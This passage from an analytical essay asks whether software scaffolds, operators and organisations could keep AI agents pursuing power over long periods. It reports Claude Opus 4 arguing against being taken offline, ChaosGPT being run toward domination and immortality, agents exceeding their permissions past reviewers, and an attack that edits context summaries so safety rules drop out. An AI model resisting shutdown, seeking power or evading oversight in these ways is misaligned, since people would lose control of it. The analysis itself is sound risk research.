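That conclusion depends on what the agent wants. A politician who wants to be a minister gains nothing if somebody else becomes one after she dies, but a woman who wants a railway built can leave the job to her daughter. Much human ambition is like the politician's. An AI system might have either kind of goal. If it wants the world's moths catalogued, it doesn't matter which system does the cataloguing.

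In that case, s should measure the survival of the goal, not the agent. Suppose that a developer has a 50% chance of replacing an agent each year, and that h is the chance that the replacement has the same goal and takes over the money, access and records that the agent has built up. The goal then survives each year with probability

s = 0.5 + 0.5h

If h, the chance that a successor shares the agent's goal, is zero, the value of the ten-year plan is 0.06, as before. The value rises to 3.4 if h is 0.5 and to 36 if h is 0.9. If h is 0.98, s returns to 0.99 and the value to 54. The agent would have reason to care a great deal about who replaced it, even if it didn't care about its own survival.

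Some tests of Claude Opus 4 fit this. Anthropic reported that in fictional scenarios where its operators planned to take it offline, the model argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement wouldn't share its values. A model that cared only about its own survival would have objected equally to any replacement. But the model may have been continuing a story, as in the blackmail test, and objecting within a single conversation is very different from looking after a successor for years.

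Other models have reacted more calmly. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. Opus 3 said it was at peace with its own retirement but hoped its "spark" would endure in some form in later models. Anthropic cautions that the setting of an interview can bias such answers.

A person who wants an heir to carry on her work has to persuade or train one, and Jones and Olken's results suggest that autocrats often fail at this. An AI system could in principle leave an exact copy. But a retired model's work normally passes to a newer model, and the developer decides what that model is like. Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus between November 2025 and September 2026. Each could have differed from the last in what it tended to pursue, as well as in what it could do.

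A goal that an operator writes into an agent's instructions is easier to preserve, because the same text can be given to the next model. When GPT-5.5 took over the café in Stockholm from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the goal was still to run a café. But the two models may interpret the same words differently, and gradual shifts in interpretation from one version to the next are harder to spot than an outright change of goal.

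### Goals that last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) consider how long goals could last if AI systems as capable as people existed. They argue that it would be feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build an institution of AI systems that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The values needn't originate with the AI systems, and could be those of a government or a single person. The institution would need enough power to defend itself, which it could have if, for example, most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up. They do not claim that anyone will build such an institution.

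Such stability would require extremely low error rates. A goal with a 99% chance of surviving each year has less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 1,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk of losing the goal must be below about one in 1.4 million, a rate no human institution has come close to.

Digital storage makes the target less far-fetched. Suppose an institution keeps seven copies of its goal in different places, each with a 1% chance of being corrupted in any year, and repairs them every year to match the majority. It would lose the goal only if at least four copies were corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 2.9 million years. The goal would then have about a 71% chance of lasting a million years. This calculation assumes that the copies are corrupted independently, so it doesn't cover a faulty update that corrupts all seven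 at once.

Preserving a text is also easier than preserving the motives of whoever acts on it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that people seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If advanced AI does the same, they write, new experiences might sometimes shift its values. They think an institution could deal with this, for instance by resetting systems to an earlier state or having other systems check them. If instead an AI system could keep its goal separate from everything it learned, as a scaffold does with a file of instructions, the goal might stay stable almost automatically.

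Resetting has a drawback, because a system that never changes also never improves. Developers replace their models mainly because the new ones are better, and an agent that refused every upgrade to protect its goal would soon face rivals that had upgraded. An institution with no serious rivals could do without improvements, but an agent still competing for power would have to choose between falling behind and risking its goal at each upgrade, unless it could check that the upgraded version had the same goal. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a language model.

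Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and says it was backed only by some informal notes by Riedel, not by an in-depth technical report. The 2022 paper provides much of the missing argument, but it is about what an institution that already had power could do. It gives much less reason to think that an agent starting with none could keep its goal through ten years of replacements that its developer controls.

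## Persistence supplied by software, operators and organisations

A goal written in an instruction file can outlast every model that works on it. This challenges the sceptics' fourth premise, that only a felt desire would keep an AI system pursuing a goal for a long time. The scaffold, the person using the agent, or the organisation paying for it might keep the system going from outside the model.

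### Looping agents in 2023

Auto-GPT, which many programmers were experimenting with in spring 2023, was an early attempt to supply persistence through software. It had a language model break a goal into smaller steps, then kept calling the model to carry them out. Its makers described it as a way to "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set", according to IFLScience's *An AI program is currently trying to destroy humanity*.

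That April, someone gave a modified version, ChaosGPT, five goals that included destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the user also described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and consult other copies of the model. The user turned on a continuous mode, which came with a warning that the program might run forever or do things the user wouldn't normally authorise, according to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*.

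ChaosGPT achieved very little. Know Your Meme lists its activities as research on nuclear weapons, failed attempts to recruit other AI tools, and some tweets. In a thread titled *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's user forum, one programmer thought the agent kept its memory only while it was running, so turning off the laptop would end the project.

ChaosGPT failed despite having an assigned goal of gaining power and a loop that could repeat indefinitely. It lacked skill, lasting memory, and authority over anyone. A stunt with a weak model is poor evidence of what a capable one would do, but it shows that giving a model such a goal and running it in a loop was already easy in 2023.

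### How a scaffold keeps an agent at work

Later scaffolds do much more than repeat. OpenAI's Codex, an agent that writes and tests software, has a feature called Goals. In an example from OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, an online shop's checkout service responds too slowly, and the user asks Codex to get 95% of responses below 120 milliseconds without breaking the tests that check whether the service works.

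The software stores this goal with the thread, meaning the conversation and the record of work done in it. When the model finishes a turn, the software calls it again with a reminder of the goal, provided the goal is still active, some of the budget is left and the user hasn't typed anything. The user therefore doesn't have to type "Keep going" after every step. If the model answers one of these automatic calls without using a tool, the software holds back the next call, whereas the island agents' software urged them to continue whenever they stopped.

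An agent can save what it learns in one attempt to a file and use it in the next. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* recommends a plan with small milestones, a test for each, and notes on past decisions so that the agent doesn't switch back and forth between two options. In Yin and colleagues' model of repeated attempts, people who improve reuse the good parts of their earlier work. Files let an agent do this even after those parts have left its context window.

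The scaffold also needs a progress check. Codex hasn't met the goal if the response time falls from 180 milliseconds to only 135, or if it falls to 110 but the other tests now fail. The model can mark the goal complete only when evidence such as a test result supports this. Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their reasoning just by reviewing it, so they need outside evidence.

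Finally, something has to produce the next task. Under Goals, the model chooses its next experiment, but the user has already decided what the experiments are for.

Each part does some of the work that ambition does for a person, and organisations have their own versions:

| Part of the scaffold | What ambition does for a person | Counterpart in an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stored goal | Keeps the aim in mind, so that she notices opportunities | Charter or legal mandate |
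| Loop that calls the model again | Gives her energy and makes her try again | Salaries and regular meetings |
| Memory files | Makes her care enough to learn from a defeat | Records and handover notes |
| Progress check | Leaves her dissatisfied until she succeeds | Targets and audits |
| Rule for the next task | Gives her a new aim after a success | Planning by managers or a board |

Memory is the part of the scaffold that corresponds least to ambition, since many ambitious people learn nothing from their defeats. Ambition also makes hardship bearable, and the scaffold's nearest equivalent to that is the budget, which sets how much the user will spend before the agent has to stop.

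Codex's Goals feature is designed to have all three marks of functional goal persistence. Codex can resume a paused goal, try another method when one fails, and stop once the evidence shows success. OpenAI also recommends that users state when the agent should give up and report what is blocking it. A user who does so has already done some of the weighing of evidence that Morton and Paul think persistence requires.

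### Codex's persistent setting

With Goals, the user decides where the work ends. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a Codex setting that removes this limit. WIRED found it in Codex's public code and reported it on 27 August. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* describes an agent that works until a person puts it to sleep and a feature called "Proactivity" that has it create its own follow-up tasks. OpenAI confirmed the experiment but had no plans to release the setting soon, according to Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026).

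*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026) examines OpenAI's instructions for the model. When the software calls the model again without a new request, the model should look for useful follow-up work. The agent sleeps between calls, waking every one to three minutes when something is about to happen and less often when progress is slow. Before each sleep it records its goal, where things stand, what would count as finished, and when it will next check.

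Suppose a user asks an agent to repair an unreliable test. The agent makes the repair, then wakes every few minutes to check whether the project's automatic tests pass. When they do, it reports back, mentions two similar faults nearby, and asks whether to fix them. It has to ask because its instructions include the rule "Persistence does not broaden that scope", so running for longer gives it no extra permissions.

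Two useful questions about any such system are who decides when it runs and who decides what it works on. In an ordinary scheduled task, the user decides both. Under Goals, the agent sets its own pace toward an end point that the user has defined. In the persistent setting, the model decides both, within the limits of its permissions. Kaplan's machine that waits for input would still be waiting in this case, but for a prompt it had scheduled itself.

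Stopping is the weakest part of this design. If a user asks the agent to monitor something, its instructions forbid it to end the job on its own, so it could keep checking and running up costs until somebody noticed. In early September the persistent setting was still unavailable because OpenAI had not enabled it on its servers.

A similar product reached paying customers within weeks. On 29 September, OpenAI began releasing Dots, agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model and keep working toward a user's goals after the user closes the chat. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each Dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When it does research on its own initiative, it can only read information. Users can watch and redirect its work and require approval for particular actions.

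### What a better scaffold adds

Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that the scaffold, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can finish. Results from the online shops in MerchantBench fit this conclusion, as Qwen3.7-Max earned nearly three times as much in the fuller scaffold as in the simple one. GPT-5.6 Sol also earned more in the fuller scaffold but worked less steadily, so a better scaffold doesn't always keep an agent busier.

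More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. Chen and colleagues describe work in which dividing a task into more pieces led to instructions that didn't fit what each step needed. They also cite a study of data-handling tasks in which agents that planned the whole job, and replanned only when necessary, were as accurate as agents that reconsidered at every step, while using a third to a half as much text. This fits Bratman's account of intention, but the result may not apply to a struggle for power, where opponents give an agent far more reasons to reconsider.

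More memory does not always help either. In another study they cite, an agent's reliability fell as records of irrelevant sessions built up in its memory, long before the memory was full. An agent ten years into a project would have many such records, so it could have the same problem.

### What summaries erase

A long task eventually produces more text than the context window can hold. Scaffolds usually deal with this by compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier text. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary leaves out is lost to the model for the rest of the session, and that one session may be compacted many times.

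*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, and about what not to do, six times more often than specifications of what to build. Many of those instructions exist only in the conversation.

Small losses add up. If each summary drops a fraction d of some kind of instruction, the share left after n summaries is

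(1 − d)^n

If each summary dropped 1% of the specifications and 6% of the instructions about how to work, 82% of the specifications but only 29% of those instructions would remain after 20 summaries. These numbers are made up, apart from the sixfold ratio between the loss rates. The calculation also applies the same risk to every instruction each time, although one that has survived several summaries is probably prominent enough to survive the next.

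With this pattern, an agent seeking power would tend to remember its goal and forget what it had promised not to do, which is close to the worst combination for everybody else. In an everyday example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a summary left out a user's condition and restated the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack in which somebody deliberately influences the summary so that it omits a legitimate safety rule.

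Conversation length is another possible cause, besides compaction. *Governance Decay* cites research by Gamage, who found that rules about what not to do weaken as a conversation gets longer, and attributed this to the model's attention being spread over more text.

One remedy is to keep such instructions out of the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a program that picks out users' conditions and stores them separately, much as Goals stores the objective. Developers could therefore protect the goal and the limits on it equally well. If they protect only the goal, the agent will retain it more reliably than the limits.

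### An ambitious operator

The simplest source of drive is a person who already has it. That person sets the aim, renews it after a defeat, and sets the next one after a success, while the agent does the work.

People already work this way on ordinary projects. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* (2026), a guide by Jason Liu, recommends keeping a permanent thread for each important piece of work, where preferences, old decisions and unfinished business accumulate. One suggested thread is a "Chief of Staff" that handles messages, meetings and follow-ups. Liu also advises on breaking ambitious goals into steps the user can verify, and on when to delegate or oversee, so the user still supplies the motivation and much of the judgement.

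A politician whose AI agents did enough of the dull work could need less stamina than her rivals. By the earlier formula, someone with poor odds at each attempt gains a great deal from being less likely to quit, so she could gain this much even if the agents did nothing to improve her campaigns. Nobody has measured whether agents have this effect on real careers.

If effort is what deters most people from seeking power, as Carlsmith thinks, AI agents that reduce the effort required might also lead more people to try, including some who are now too lazy.

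If the operator loses interest, a Dot would have nobody to approve its actions, and eventually nobody to pay for it. But if the aim belongs to an organisation, somebody else can take over from the operator.

### Firms and states

English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757, long after the founders had died, its army won the battle of Plassey in Bengal, and eight years later the company gained the right to collect taxes there. By the time the British government took over in 1858, the company had ruled much of India through generations of clerks, soldiers and directors, many of whom were there for the salary or the chance to trade on the side.

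The company's charter and its shareholders' wish for dividends gave it a reason to continue that didn't depend on any one person. States persist in a similar way on a larger scale. A tax office sends out tax demands every year, whether or not anyone who works there cares about the power of the state. This may be why Jones and Olken detected no change in economic growth after the deaths of democratic leaders, who work within stronger rules than autocrats do.

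Felt ambition still played a part in these examples. Robert Clive, who commanded the East India Company's army at Plassey, was extremely ambitious and went home very rich. Roles and rules may help an organisation keep power more than gain it, or they may help it gain power by giving people like Clive an army to use.

A firm that runs AI agents has much of what ChaosGPT lacked, including money, legal standing and people willing to deal with it. It can replace one model with the next, as it does with staff, and an aim like higher profits is never finished. It might also keep an agent running only because nobody has remembered to cancel a subscription that renews automatically.

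The people in an organisation can restrain its leaders. Clerks and soldiers can refuse orders, leak or resign, and rulers who depend on them have to take that into account. A firm staffed by AI agents might lose this restraint, because if an agent refuses, its owner can try another model.

### Repetition without judgement

One objection is that a loop supplies repetition, but a long pursuit needs judgement about when to change course. There is good evidence for this. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* reports that in ProAgentBench, a test based on more than 28,000 real events, the best model judged correctly only 64.4% of the time whether to step in and help a user at that moment. ChatGPT Pulse, an OpenAI product that wrote a daily briefing for each user, brought up matters that users had settled weeks earlier, and OpenAI withdrew it after nine months.

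A progress check supplies some of the missing judgement when the result is easy to test, as when an agent is fixing a slow checkout page. The results of trying to gain power are slow to appear and hard to interpret. An agent that loses a vote can't easily tell whether to try again, change its allies or give up, and no rule in the scaffold will settle the question. For now, the objection is therefore strong for agents that nobody supervises, but weak where an ambitious operator can supply the judgement as well as the aim.

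Sceptics claimed that AI systems would lack drive. If software, operators and organisations supply the persistence, the remaining objection is that these systems would lack skill, which developers are working hardest to improve.

### Who holds the switch

Another objection is that whoever controls the scaffold can turn it off. OpenAI designed Goals on this principle. The model can start a goal and can mark it complete when the evidence supports this, but the user or the system controls pausing, resuming and clearing it.

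An off switch protects people only if someone who wants to use it is paying attention. An operator using agents to gain power does not want to stop them, and other users may not look closely. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* cites figures from Anthropic showing that people approve 93% of an agent's permission requests, and that an automated reviewer missed 17% of the cases in which an agent had overstepped.

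The more often an agent wakes, the more chances a reviewer has to miss an overstep. If an agent woke every two minutes and overstepped once in 1,000 wakings, it would overstep about five times a week. A reviewer that missed 17% of these cases would let one through roughly every eight days.

The developer may not be able to switch the agent off. OpenAI published its instructions for the persistent setting under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so a user could pair them with a model running on his own computers. Even then, somebody could switch the agent off. The objection shows that people could end the pursuit, not that it would end by itself for lack of drive.

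### A motive to build the scaffold

Companies build scaffolds and sell them because customers want agents that finish the job, so an AI system can have a scaffold without first having a motive to build one. This answers the last objection, that a scaffold can't be the source of a system's motive because the system would need a motive before it built the scaffold. The objection would be decisive if AI systems had to build their own.

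An assigned task can also give an agent a reason to extend its scaffold. An agent might set an alarm to check on a repair only because it wants to complete the repair. In the attack on Hugging Face, a message board kept information available beyond any single agent's run, though the aim of the attack was still to pass a test.

To keep such a structure going after the task ended, for an aim that nobody had assigned, an agent would need a goal of its own that extended beyond the task. No published case shows an agent doing this. The objection therefore supports the narrower claim that today's AI systems are unlikely to start a long pursuit of power by themselves, but not the premise that nothing could sustain the pursuit once a person had started it.
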